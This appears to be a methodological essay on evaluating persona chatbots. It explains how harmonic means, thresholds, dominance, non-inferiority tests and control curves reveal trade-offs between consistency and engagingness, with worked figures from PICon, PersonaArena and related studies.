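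Each interview has 50 turns. The first ten are background questions, such as the interviewee's year of birth. The other 40 build on earlier answers. An interviewee with a job might have to name the company, then name their manager, then describe their route to work. GPT-5 asks the questions, while another model picks out claims that a web search could check. The interviewee confirms whether each search result is about the right person, place or organisation. The interview ends with the same ten background questions.

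Kim and colleagues interviewed ten personas from each of eight groups. One group is from Character.ai, and two use models trained for role-play, OpenCharacter and Abdulhai and colleagues' Consistent LLM. The other five use Gemini 3 Flash with different kinds of persona. One of these five, called Descriptive Personas here, comes from *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025). For comparison, 63 people answered as themselves. They were mostly in their twenties to forties, and many were Korean.

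*Internal consistency* is the harmonic mean of two rates:

- cooperativeness = turns with a substantive answer / all turns
- non-contradiction = 1 − (turns that contradict earlier answers / all turns after the first substantive answer).

The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares each answer with everything the interviewee has said before, so it can find contradictions that appear only when three or more statements are combined. For example, one persona named its spouse, later said that this person had died in 2004, and then gave 2018 as the date on their marriage certificate.

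*External consistency* is the harmonic mean of coverage and non-refutation. Coverage is the share of turns with at least one searchable claim, and non-refutation is the average share of confirmed claims that the search did not refute. *Retest consistency* is the share of background questions that got the same answer twice.

| Group | Cooperativeness | Non-contradiction | Internal | Coverage | Non-refutation | External | Retest |
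|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Nemotron | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Human Simulacra | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Character.ai | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| DeepPersona | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| Descriptive Personas | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
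| Twin 2K 500 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| Consistent LLM | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| OpenCharacter | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

On non-contradiction alone, Consistent LLM beats people by 0.96 to 0.94. But it gave a substantive answer in only 20% of turns, compared with 86% for people, and often replied with something irrelevant. The harmonic means of the group averages are

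Consistent LLM: 2 × 0.96 × 0.20 / (0.96 + 0.20) = 0.33

People: 2 × 0.94 × 0.86 / (0.94 + 0.86) = 0.90.

The plain averages are 0.58 and 0.90. Even if Consistent LLM had never contradicted itself, it would have scored only 0.33 because its cooperativeness was so low.

Its published score is 0.31, slightly below this calculation, because Kim and colleagues scored each persona separately and averaged the results. A drop in the lower score reduces the harmonic mean more than an equal rise increases it. Suppose two personas both have a non-contradiction rate of 0.96 and have cooperativeness scores of 0.10 and 0.30. Their harmonic means are 0.18 and 0.46, which average 0.32. Averaging their cooperativeness first gives 0.20, and a harmonic mean of 0.33. The gap grows as the personas' cooperativeness scores move further apart, so a paper should state which calculation it used. Scoring each persona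 first is preferable, because a talkative persona then can't fully make up for an evasive one.

The non-contradiction rate is also biased, because it counts evasive turns as free of contradiction. Consistent LLM contradicted itself in 4% of turns and gave substantive answers in 20%. If every contradiction came in a substantive answer, one in five of those answers contradicted an earlier statement, compared with about one in 14 for people. The true figure may be lower, since an irrelevant reply can also contradict an earlier one. OpenCharacter's irrelevant replies must often have done so, because it contradicted itself in 46% of turns but gave substantive answers in only 11%. Evaluators should still report contradictions per substantive answer as well, since Consistent LLM's apparent lead over people may come entirely from answering less often.

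### Two reversals in the PICon results

DeepPersona rarely contradicted itself but avoided many questions, while Character.ai answered more questions and contradicted itself more often. Which one ranks higher depends on the type of mean used to combine the consistency and engagingness scores.

| Group | Plain average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPersona | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
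| Character.ai | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

These figures come from the group averages, which is why Character.ai gets 0.78 here and 0.77 in the published results. The differences between the agents are too small to establish which is better. With ten personas per group, the standard error of the difference in published internal consistency is about 0.03, three times the difference.

The second reversal, in external consistency, is less welcome. The plain average puts people very slightly ahead of Character.ai (0.730 to 0.725), but the harmonic mean puts Character.ai clearly ahead (0.71 to 0.66 in the published results). Searches refuted 21% of Character.ai's claims on average and only 5% of people's, but Character.ai gained more from its high coverage than it lost through false claims.

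People's coverage was low partly because the questions were about personal memories, which a web search often can't check, so their low coverage is hardly a fault. The harmonic mean depends most on the lowest score, so it suits only scores for which a low value is a failure.

Kim and colleagues combine the three kinds of consistency by plotting them on three axes and measuring the area of the resulting triangle. As a share of the largest possible triangle, the area is (IE + ER + RI) / 3, where I, E and R are internal, external and retest consistency. Calculated from group averages, the scores are 0.69 for people, 0.60 for Nemotron and 0.06 for Consistent LLM. A chatbot that always said "I don't know" would score 0 despite its perfect retest consistency, because its internal and external consistency would both be 0.

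### Minimums and dominance

A minimum requirement is easy to explain, but the winner can depend on where the evaluator sets it. For example, an evaluator could require the eight groups of agents to reach a minimum cooperativeness, then rank those that do by non-contradiction.

| Minimum cooperativeness | Groups that pass | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | Nemotron, Human Simulacra, Character.ai | Nemotron |
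| 0.72 | Human Simulacra, Character.ai | Human Simulacra |
| 0.75 | Character.ai | Character.ai |

A minimum of 0.72, which is two standard deviations below the human average, excludes Nemotron by 0.01. Nemotron's cooperativeness score has a standard error of about 0.05, so that exclusion could easily be due to chance. Evaluators should fix the minimum before they see any results and base it on what the chatbot is for. A simulated patient, for example, has to answer enough questions for a trainee to reach a diagnosis.

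Reporting the two scores in separate columns avoids having to choose a formula to combine them. For example, DeepPersona scores better than Consistent LLM on both cooperativeness and non-contradiction, so any weighted average or harmonic mean with positive weights would also rank it higher.

Comparing agents by dominance often leaves no single winner. None of the other agents dominates Nemotron, Human Simulacra, Character.ai or DeepPersona. In the PersonaChat ratings, giving the retrieval model a persona raised its consistency slightly but lowered its engagingness, so neither version dominates the other and the result doesn't support a claim of overall improvement.

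Dominance also can't eliminate an empty chatbot unless another chatbot matches its perfect consistency. Even people don't dominate Consistent LLM, because they contradicted themselves slightly more often. It is sensible to set a minimum for engagingness first, then check for dominance among the chatbots that meet it.

### Weights and scales

The choice of equal weights also affects the ranking. If cooperativeness counts for 55% of the average and non-contradiction for 45%, Character.ai moves just ahead of DeepPersona. An evaluator can test how much the ranking depends on the weights by recalculating it with several plausible ones.

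The harmonic mean also depends on where the scale starts. Suppose one chatbot scores 5 for consistency and 2 for engagingness on a scale from 1 to 5, and another scores 3 and 2.7. Their harmonic means are 2.86 and 2.84, so the first chatbot ranks slightly higher. Converting each rating x to (x − 1) / 4, so that the lowest possible rating counts as 0, changes the harmonic means to 0.40 and 0.46, and the second chatbot ranks higher. Evaluators should make this conversion before taking a harmonic mean.

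The main problem with a plain average is that scores with a wider spread have more influence on the ranking. *PingPong* averages character consistency, entertainment value and fluency with equal weights. Among its ten leading English models, fluency ranges only from 4.79 to 4.94, while entertainment ranges from 4.02 to 4.46, so entertainment affects the ranking much more. Dividing each score by its standard deviation would even out their influence, but then adding or removing one model could change how the others rank.

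### Cooperativeness is not engagingness

*PICon* handles empty replies well, but it does not measure whether anyone would enjoy the conversation. A chatbot that answered *PICon*'s questions with "1983", "Leeds" and "two children" could get a perfect score for internal consistency and still be tedious.

Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, provide evidence that substantive replies are not enough to earn a chatbot high ratings. Students held 400 conversations with four chatbots and rated their quality. Trained annotators then marked each chatbot turn for 16 behaviours, including sharing facts, preferences or details of the chatbot's life. Overall, measures of how much knowledge the chatbots expressed predicted the students' ratings poorly, while measures of relevance, emotional understanding and consistency predicted them much better.

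Perfect cooperativeness is also an unnatural target. In *PICon*, 14% of people's turns contained no substantive answer, even though Kim and colleagues had asked them to answer sincerely. When asked the background questions again, some people replied with something like "I already answered that", and the judge marked this as inconsistent. A chatbot that gave its year of birth twice would score higher, although the human reply is arguably more lifelike. One remedy is to give no extra credit for cooperativeness above the human level.

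Declining to answer is sometimes right. *Memory-Driven Role-Playing* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2026) tests models that play characters from novels. Some questions ask about things the character can't know, such as later events in the plot. On one of the paper's scores, a model does better if it expresses uncertainty, refuses or makes a reasonable guess than if it confidently invents an answer. *PICon* would count many of the same refusals as uncooperative.

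An evaluator can allow for this by marking in advance which questions the persona can answer. Suppose it can answer 40 out of 50. A chatbot that answers those 40 and declines the other ten has a cooperativeness of 0.80, while one that also invents answers to the other ten has 1.00. If the score is instead the share of questions handled correctly, the first chatbot gets 1.00 and the second gets 0.80.

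Two chatbots can also lose points for opposite reasons. In further interviews, Kim and colleagues questioned one persona from each group on a single topic. The Consistent LLM and OpenCharacter personas withdrew under detailed questioning, whereas the Character.ai and Human Simulacra personas kept answering but contradicted themselves more. These problems need different remedies, but the combined score doesn't show which one a chatbot has.

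*PersonaChatBench* (2026) shows how the separate parts of a combined score can explain a change in it. In its travel-planning task, an assistant's score is the share of the user's choices it recorded multiplied by the average quality of those recorded choices. Scores fell by 13.1 points when simulated users had personas instead of behaving neutrally. The quality of the recorded choices hardly changed, and the whole loss came from choices the assistant never recorded.

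### Whether two scores measure two things

Separate columns are useful only if they contain different information. Finch and colleagues tested this by predicting the students' quality ratings from all the measures of a given type, then removing one measure at a time, always the one whose removal worsened the prediction least. If the prediction hardly gets worse without a measure, the remaining measures already contain most of its information about quality.

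When annotators marked self-contradiction and inappropriate repetition turn by turn, each label added distinct information. Ratings of whole conversations overlapped much more with one another. The turn-by-turn labels were also more sensitive, with self-contradiction differing significantly between five of the six pairs of chatbots, while a whole-conversation rating of consistency differed significantly between two. But turn-by-turn labeling took a median of 15.2 minutes per conversation, compared with 2.8 minutes for the whole-conversation ratings.

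These results suggest counting contradictions and repetition turn by turn, and asking about enjoyment once at the end. The study covered only four chatbots, all from 2021 or earlier, so evaluators should check for the same overlap in their own data.

Role-play studies also find that the qualities are partly separate. Wang and colleagues combined three measures of how well models use their persona and compared the result with how natural and coherent the replies were. The correlation was 0.35, so the two share about 12% of their variance.

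*RP-Bench*, a community leaderboard with 2,013 votes on 20 models, describes engagement and reliability as independent. Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and GPT-4.1 were best at following rules, while voters preferred Gemma, Mistral and Gemini models. Correlations between the leaderboard's LLM judges and its voters ranged from −0.31 to −0.07. With only 20 models, these figures are compatible with no correlation, but they don't support using the judges in place of the voters.

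### Richness as a score of its own

Several recent benchmarks score richness or engagement separately from consistency. CharacterBench, which *AdaMARP* (2026) uses to test role-playing models, has a score for sustaining the user's interest. *From Facts to Insights* (2026) rates information richness, logical quality, character consistency and conversational attractiveness. Its judge penalises noncommittal "on one hand, on the other hand" replies under logical quality, so a chatbot that avoids contradictions by never taking a position still loses points.

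*PersonaArena* (Shi, Lian and colleagues, 2026) measures *interaction richness*, the breadth and depth of a character's social responses, alongside seven other scores. The model under test plays an ordinary person in a simulated scene, such as a family gathering, while other models play the supporting characters. Three LLM judges score the result, and a fourth model settles large disagreements.

An example from Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, shows why richness needs its own score. The model played Emma, an introverted woman with an unresolved past. When a former love interest spoke to her, she replied, "Do you think I'm being too quiet about my past?" She gave the same reply when her mother brought her tea and asked a gentle question. The line suits Emma and contradicts nothing. Across all its scenes, the model averaged 3.37 for personality traits and 2.56 for interaction richness, its lowest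 score.

The final *PersonaArena* score is a plain average, in which richness counts for only one-eighth. Qwen3-14B therefore finishes just ahead of GPT-oss.

| Model | Knowledge accuracy | Interaction richness | Average of all eight scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 4.307 | 2.967 | 3.589 |
| GPT-oss | 4.013 | 3.280 | 3.567 |

GPT-oss scores higher on five of the eight qualities, but Qwen3-14B's lead on knowledge accuracy offsets most of that advantage. The harmonic mean reverses the order given by the average, at 3.556 to 3.552. Both overall gaps are small enough to call a tie, but the difference in richness is larger than the variation between runs. Someone choosing a model for conversation would learn more from the richness scores than from the average.

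The judges' richness scores correlated with human ratings at 0.63, about the same as for most of the other qualities. The human ratings came from four graduate annotators who read the scenes, so they don't show that people would enjoy talking to the characters.

MiniMax, a company that makes role-play models, scores chatbots by detecting errors, because it finds a wrong reply easier to define than an ideal one. For example, a character who hides affection behind coldness breaks character by simply saying "Yes, I really like you". Counting only such errors would favour bland chatbots, as counting contradictions does. But *Role Play Bench* (2026), the published version of its benchmark, also penalises repetition and stagnation, and checks whether replies give the user a reason to continue.

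A separate column helps only if it affects the decision. *PingPong* lists refusals beside its combined score but leaves them out of the ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first in English, even though 28% of its conversations contained a refusal. Claude 3 Opus, which refused in 22% of its conversations, had the highest scores among the leading ten for both character consistency and entertainment, but a penalty for long replies kept it out of first place.

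## Testing whether a gain in consistency cost engagingness

Developers often report that a new version of a chatbot is more consistent than the old one and about as engaging. Showing that it is more consistent requires evidence of a difference, but showing that it is about as engaging requires evidence that any loss is small, which takes a different test. An evaluator can check both claims in five steps.

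1. Before collecting any ratings, fix a margin, meaning the largest loss of engagingness that would be acceptable.
2. Give both versions the same contexts, and have the same people rate both qualities.
3. Calculate the difference between the versions on each rating, with a 95% interval.
4. Accept the claim only if the whole interval for consistency lies above zero and the whole interval for engagingness lies above minus the margin.
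5. Check whether the gain in consistency survives when the two versions are equally specific.

The engagingness condition in step 4 is a *non-inferiority test*. Because the claim must meet both conditions, a lucky result on one is not enough, and the evaluator doesn't need to correct for running two tests. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a study of decision models, uses the same pair of conditions. It counts a method as more efficient only if the outcome is non-inferior and the interval for some resource, such as computing time, shows reduced use.

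The 2020 paper *Will I Sound Like Me?* makes a good worked example, because Kim and colleagues had people rate both qualities.

### A chatbot with an imaginary listener

A chatbot writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Kim and colleagues change those probabilities without retraining the chatbot.

1. The ordinary chatbot gives token u the probability S(u | i), where i is its persona. It also works out the probability of u under two other personas, the *distractors*.
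2. An imaginary listener guesses which of the three personas the speaker has. The listener is not a separate model, only a calculation from the chatbot's own probabilities:

   L(i | u) = S(u | i)^β p(i) / Σ S(u | j)^β p(j), summed over the three personas j.

Here p(i), which starts at 1/3, is the listener's belief before the new token, and β sets how much the new token counts. The chatbot picks the token with the highest value of S(u | i) × L(i | u)^α, and the listener's guess becomes the starting belief for the next token.

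The setting α controls how much the listener affects the chatbot's replies. At 0, the chatbot behaves as before. Suppose that the vegetarian swimmer has begun a sentence with "Tonight I'm eating", that only three next words are possible, and that β is 1.

| Next word | Probability for the swimmer (α = 0) | Probability for the two distractors | Listener's belief in the swimmer | Probability at α = 2 | Probability at α = 8 |
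|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "something" | 0.50 | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| "ribs" | 0.30 | 0.50, 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.11 | Below 0.01 |
| "lentils" | 0.20 | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.99 |

"Ribs" loses weight because the distractors are more likely to say it. "Something" also loses weight, because any of the three could say it. A penalty on contradictions would not affect "something", since it contradicts nothing. This method therefore discourages empty replies, and its main risk is the opposite, that replies restate the persona.

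### The two intervals

Kim and colleagues applied the method to TransferTransfo, the chatbot that won the automatic part of the ConvAI2 competition. They sampled 250 examples and had three crowdworkers judge each. The judges saw the persona, the conversation and one reply, and scored the reply's consistency as 1 (consistent), 0 (neutral) or −1 (contradictory) and its engagingness on a four-point scale. The researchers also published scores adjusted for how harsh or lenient each judge was.

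If the two samples are independent, the standard error of a difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the difference.

| Rating | Original (standard error) | With listener (standard error) | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, raw | 0.53 (0.02) | 0.61 (0.02) | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.14 |
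| Engagingness, raw | 2.48 (0.03) | 2.55 (0.03) | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| Consistency, adjusted | 0.44 (0.01) | 0.52 (0.01) | 0.08 | 0.05 to 0.11 |
| Engagingness, adjusted | 2.48 (0.01) | 2.52 (0.01) | 0.04 | 0.01 to 0.07 |

Both intervals for consistency lie above zero, so the gain is probably real. But an average gain of 0.08 could mean that 8 replies in 100 went from neutral to consistent, or that 4 in 100 went from contradictory to consistent. Publishing the share of replies that received each score would have shown which.

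### Why "no significant difference" is not "no loss"

The raw interval for engagingness includes zero, so an ordinary significance test finds no significant difference between the two versions. This doesn't show that there was no loss, because an ordinary test can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no difference but never for it (Halsey, 2025, *Saying 'no' with confidence*). A small enough study will find no significant difference between almost any two chatbots. With standard errors like these, the test would miss a true loss of 0.05 about 78% of the time.

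*Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue* (Chawla, Rashkin and colleagues, 2024) examines a related trade-off in chatbots that answer from a source document. People rated each reply for specificity and for *attribution*, meaning whether the document supports what the reply asserts. A chatbot with control codes that encourage attribution scored higher than the plain model for attribution (0.907 against 0.880) but lower for specificity (0.718 against 0.761).

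If we treat the samples as independent, the 95% interval for the change in specificity runs from −0.090 to 0.004. The interval just includes zero, so an author could truthfully write that specificity "did not differ significantly", but the data are also compatible with a loss of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption. *Multiple testing* (2026) writes its hypotheses as

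H₀: μ_N − μ_S ≤ −Δ and H₁: μ_N − μ_S > −Δ,

where μ_N and μ_S are the averages for the new and the standard version and Δ is the margin. The test presumes an unacceptable loss until the data rule it out, so a study that is too small fails instead of passing.

With a margin of 0.05, the raw engagingness ratings from Kim and colleagues give

z = (0.07 + 0.05) / 0.042 = 2.8,

and a one-sided p-value of about 0.002. The method passes. Looking at the interval gives the same answer, since its lower limit of −0.01 is above −0.05. Rounding in the published figures can't change this, because even the least favourable values they could stand for give a lower limit of −0.04. The control codes in the study by Chawla and colleagues would fail with the same margin.

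The 0.05 margin is only an illustration, because Kim and colleagues set none. An evaluator who picks a margin after seeing the results can nearly always find one that gives a pass. The choice hardly matters here, because the method passes with any margin above about 0.013. Missing margins are common elsewhere. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed language model was equivalent to the original and found that none had stated a numerical margin beforehand.

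### Choosing the margin

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, recommends basing the margin on something substantive instead of picking a round number. For engagingness, the evaluator could ask how much enjoyment users would give up for a chatbot that contradicts itself less.

*Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* (Axelsson, 2025) describes a more mechanical rule used in medicine. Researchers take the 95% interval for the standard treatment's advantage over a placebo and set the margin at no more than half the interval's lower limit. A new treatment that passes should then still be better than the placebo. For a chatbot, the obvious placebo is a deliberately bland bot. If the 95% interval for the old version's lead over the bland bot is 0.30 to 0.50 points on engagingness,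 the margin should be no more than 0.15.

*Superiority and non-inferiority* argues that the margin should equal the smallest difference that matters, whether the test concerns a gain or a loss. A developer who would advertise a gain of 0.05 therefore can't dismiss a loss of 0.05 as negligible. Kim and colleagues call engagingness scores of 2.48 and 2.55 similar, so by their usage a score that fell by 0.07 would also count as similar.

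Axelsson warns that small losses can add up when each new treatment only has to be non-inferior to the last. If ten successive versions of a chatbot each lost 0.04 points, all would pass with a margin of 0.05, but the tenth would be 0.4 points below the original. Including the original version in every comparison prevents this.

### How many replies the test needs

Singh gives a planning formula for the number of test items. Adapted to two independent samples, it is

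n = 2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² × SD² / (m + d)²,

where n is the number of items per system, m is the margin and d is the true difference (negative for a loss). The constants correspond to a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of passing. If Kim and colleagues calculated their standard error of 0.03 over 250 items, the standard deviation is 0.03 × √250 = 0.47.

| Margin | True loss of 0.02 | No true difference | True gain of 0.02 |
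|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 430 | 280 | 190 |
| 0.05 | 3,100 | 1,100 | 570 |
| 0.02 | Impossible | 7,000 | 1,700 |

With a margin of 0.05 and no true difference, the test needs about 1,100 items per system, more than four times the 250 that Kim and colleagues had. The stricter 95% interval in step 4 raises this to about 1,400. With 250 items, a method that left engagingness unchanged would pass about 22% of the time. Kim and colleagues' method passed because it happened to score higher than the original.

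Calculating the standard error instead from all 750 ratings, as if they were independent, would raise the required number. Three ratings of one reply tend to be alike, so they contain less information than ratings of three different replies. The same applies to turns from one conversation. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes a non-inferiority test for such clustered data.

Using the same contexts for both versions reduces the number of items needed. Some contexts make an interesting reply easier than others, and subtracting one version's score from the other's on the same context removes that variation. If the paired scores correlate at r, the number needed is multiplied by 1 − r, so a correlation of 0.3 would reduce 1,100 items to about 780. Singh found much larger reductions for compressed models, from 2.3 to 14.7 times fewer items depending on the benchmark. But a compressed model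 gives mostly the same answers as its original, whereas two chatbots may reply quite differently.

### What happens as alpha rises

The human ratings cover only one of the three base models that Kim and colleagues tested. They also cover only single replies, so they can't show whether a chatbot repeats itself from one reply to the next.

The ratings also appear to come from a weaker setting of the method than its strongest results. In the ranking test of Welleck and colleagues, which used α = 8, the method cut the share of contradictory first choices from 46.5% to 19.7% for TransferTransfo. The share of neutral first choices barely changed, from 16.0% to 15.7%, so the improvement didn't come from choosing empty replies more often. The researchers used α = 2 for PersonaChat conversations, which the judges presumably rated. The ranking test can't show how α = 8 affects the writing, because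 the model only chooses among existing replies.

In one published example, the persona describes a construction worker who enjoys building houses and has five cats that are special to him. It contains eight content words, counting different forms of a word as one.

| α | Reply | Persona words used, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "i'm a construction worker. i'm going to be a vet." | 2 |
| 2 | "i work construction. i'm a construction worker." | 2 |
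| 8 | "construction work is great. i build houses for my cats." | 5 |
| 10 | "construction workers earn 5 cats so building houses affords us special pets", followed by broken words | 7 |

This is a small example of a *trade-off curve*, with one setting varied and everything else fixed. With the setting at 0, the chatbot claims two conflicting careers. At 2 the conflict is gone, but the reply makes the same point twice and is a poor answer to the other speaker, who has just said that they hope to become a professional footballer. By 10 the listener's influence is so strong that the reply is ungrammatical and made of fragments of the persona.

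One example isn't enough to find the best setting. Judges would have to rate both qualities at several values of α, and the evaluator would then plot average engagingness against average consistency. If the curve is flat up to α = 2 and then drops, 2 is a sensible choice. If it slopes down from the start, every gain in consistency lowers engagingness.

TransferTransfo seems to have mentioned its persona a great deal even before the change. Its C score was 0.86 before and 0.97 after, while people averaged 0.33 in the tests by Lin and colleagues. The judges' consistency rating also rewards agreement with the persona, so part of its rise could come from the chatbot restating its persona.

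### Comparing replies that say equally much

A chatbot that is non-inferior on engagingness may have become more consistent by being more careful, or by asserting less and making up for the lost interest in another way, such as by asking questions. Step 5 distinguishes between these possibilities.

The simplest method is to count contradictions per checkable statement. Suppose the old version of a chatbot makes 300 checkable statements in 200 replies, and 24 of them contradict its persona. The new version makes 150 in 200 replies, and 12 contradict it. Contradictions fall from 12 to 6 per 100 replies but stay at 8 per 100 statements, so the whole gain came from asserting less. For contradictions between a chatbot's own replies, the divisor should be the number of pairs of statements.

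Reply length is quicker to measure than the number of statements and can stand in for it. Suppose that, for both versions, 2% of short replies and 10% of long ones contain a contradiction. If 30% of the old version's replies are short and 80% of the new one's are, the overall rates are 7.6% and 3.6%. The overall rate falls by more than half only because more of the replies are short. Length is a rough guide, since "Ribs!" asserts more than "Well, I suppose that really depends on the day."

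Restating the persona needs a separate check. *FaithDial* (2022), a dataset of conversations based on source documents, notes that a chatbot can easily stay faithful to a document by copying it. It measures copying in two ways taken from research on summaries. *Coverage* is the share of a reply's words that also appear in the source, and *density* is the average length of the copied passages. If the persona is used as the source, both would be higher for a chatbot that recites it. Function words such as "I" and "a" inflate coverage in short replies, so they are better left out.

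### The control curve

Research on automatic summaries has a more thorough method. A summary is *faithful* if the article supports everything in it, so a system can easily produce faithful summaries by copying. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) asked how much of the reported progress in faithfulness came from copying.

In one study, researchers sorted pairs of news articles and headlines by how much each headline copied from its article, then split them into four equal groups. They trained the same model, BART, separately on each group, with nothing to encourage faithfulness. The four control models took 50%, 61%, 74% and 87% of their words from the article, and raters judged 72%, 80%, 87% and 89% of their output faithful, respectively. Joining these points gives a *control curve*, which shows how faithful a model can be expected to be from copying alone.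 A better method has to lie above the curve, meaning that it is more faithful than a control model that copies the same amount.

Ladhak and colleagues compared several systems with this curve. *Loss Truncation* drops the training examples that are hardest for the model to predict. *DAE* trains only on words that an automatic checker labels as factual. Their own *selector* takes the four control models' outputs for an article, keeps those that a classifier labels as faithful, and picks the one that copies least. The curve values below lie on straight lines between the control points.

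| System | Words copied | Rated faithful | Curve at the same level of copying | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| DAE | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

Loss Truncation scores 3.8 points higher than the ordinary model and DAE 3.0 points higher, but neither scores higher than a control that copies equally much. The selector has the smallest gain over the ordinary model, 0.8 points, but is the only one of the three above the curve. Each score comes from three ratings of each of 200 summaries, which gives a standard error of roughly 1.4 to 2.4 points, so the selector's lead is suggestive at best. On a second dataset, of how-to articles, DAE was above the curve, although the paper's tables give different scores for the ordinary model there.

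The method depends on variety in the training data. If all the example summaries copy about equally, splitting them into groups won't produce different controls.

### Trade-off curves in dialogue

Chawla and colleagues plotted a trade-off curve between attribution and specificity in dialogue without training extra models. They took one chatbot that answers from a document and hid varying numbers of words from it. Hiding parts of the conversation raised the automatic score for attribution and lowered the one for specificity. Hiding parts of the document did the reverse. A new method has to beat this curve, because hiding words is enough to raise either score at the other's expense.

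The study also shows the danger of matching chatbots on a poor measure of specificity. The automatic score was the probability DialoGPT assigned to a reply as the next turn, and DialoGPT favours short, bland phrases. When the researchers revised one chatbot's reply plans to suit the automatic metrics, its specificity score rose from 0.368 to 0.376, but people's rating of its specificity fell from 0.777 to 0.762. Matching on the number of checkable statements avoids this problem, because bland phrases don't add to that number.

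Daheim, Dziri and colleagues (2023) compared three ratings in *Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation*. They trained a copy of a chatbot to make unsupported claims, then subtracted from the original chatbot what the copy had learned, giving more weight to the parameters most responsible for those claims. In one variant, they also added what a second copy had learned from replies that paraphrase. Three experts rated 218 replies based on Wikipedia.

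| Model | Supported by the document | Connects with the other speaker (1–3) | Paraphrasing (1–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.3% | 1.74 | 1.19 |
| Control tokens | 85.5% | 1.58 | 1.12 |
| Control tokens and subtraction | 96.8% | 1.50 | 1.08 |
| Subtraction and paraphrasing | 75.1% | 1.62 | 1.25 |

In the first three rows, every gain in support comes with a loss on both other ratings. The paraphrasing variant connects less well with the other speaker than the original does, although it scores slightly higher in two columns and would appear to avoid the trade-off on a plot of support against paraphrasing. The engagingness rating remains necessary because even when two systems match on one quality, one can be worse on others.

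For a persona chatbot, a control curve could come from prompting the old version to give less or more detail, at four or five levels, and rating the consistency of each. A second control would cover restating. To see how it would work, imagine replacing a random share x of TransferTransfo's replies with a sentence from the persona, which always scores 1 for consistency. Matching the listener method's score requires

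0.53 × (1 − x) + 1 × x = 0.61,

so x is 0.17, or about one reply in six. If judges rated a bare persona sentence at 2.0 for engagingness, the average would fall from 2.48 to 2.40. The listener method reached the same consistency with 2.55, so it would lie well above this control. The 2.0 is a guess, however, and judges who see one reply at a time might not find a persona sentence dull at all.

### Why a positive correlation does not make consistency free

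*Sketch-Fill-A-R* (Shum, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) describes a chatbot that first writes a template with gaps, such as "i love to ... and ...", then fills the gaps with words from its persona and keeps the most fluent result. Five judges rated each of 100 replies. Their ratings of consistency and engagingness correlated at 0.67, which could suggest that raising one raises the other.

Part of the correlation between consistency and engagingness comes from their definitions. Judges rated replies on consistency, defined as not contradicting the previous conversation, and on engagingness, defined as fitting that conversation and making it likely to continue. A reply that ignores what came before would do badly on both. Shum and colleagues acknowledge that the two concepts may partly overlap. Fluency explains little of the correlation. It correlates with the two ratings at 0.40 and 0.46, and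 controlling for it still leaves a correlation of about 0.60 between them.

Even a perfect correlation between consistency and engagingness would describe only the replies that a chatbot gives now. Suppose 20 of its 100 replies are garbled and score 1 out of 5 on both qualities, while the other 80 are good and score 4 on both. The correlation is 1, and both averages are 3.4. A developer then makes the chatbot recite its persona in every reply, and judges give each reply 5 for consistency and 2 for engagingness. The original correlation could not have predicted this drop in engagingness, because none of the original replies were recitations.

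In longer conversations, Sketch-Fill-A-R beat an older model on both qualities, scoring 3.72 against 2.15 for consistency and 2.41 against 1.93 for engagingness. It was also much more repetitive, with only 14% of its three-word sequences new, compared with 55% for the older model. Shum and colleagues attribute its consistency to this narrower set of replies and its engagingness to questions, which appeared in 49 of 100 replies, against 15 for the older model. The two gains may therefore have separate causes, and the narrower replies could have lowered engagingness by less than the questions raised it. Testing a version with the questions but without the templates would show whether the narrower replies lowered engagingness.

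Correlating changes in the two ratings is more informative than correlating the ratings themselves. For each context, the evaluator subtracts the old version's ratings from the new version's, then checks whether engagingness fell where consistency rose most.

### Who does the rating

Scores from different studies are rarely comparable, even for the same chatbot. Shum and colleagues compared the older model with several versions of their own, one at a time. Its consistency score was 3.60 and 3.57 against two versions that wrote clumsily, but 3.18 against a fluent one. Its engagingness score also fell, from 3.81 and 3.77 to 3.51. The judges may have been harsher in the third test, or the older model may have looked better next to clumsy writing. An evaluator who takes the old version's score from an earlier study could mistake such a shift for a gain or a loss in the new version.

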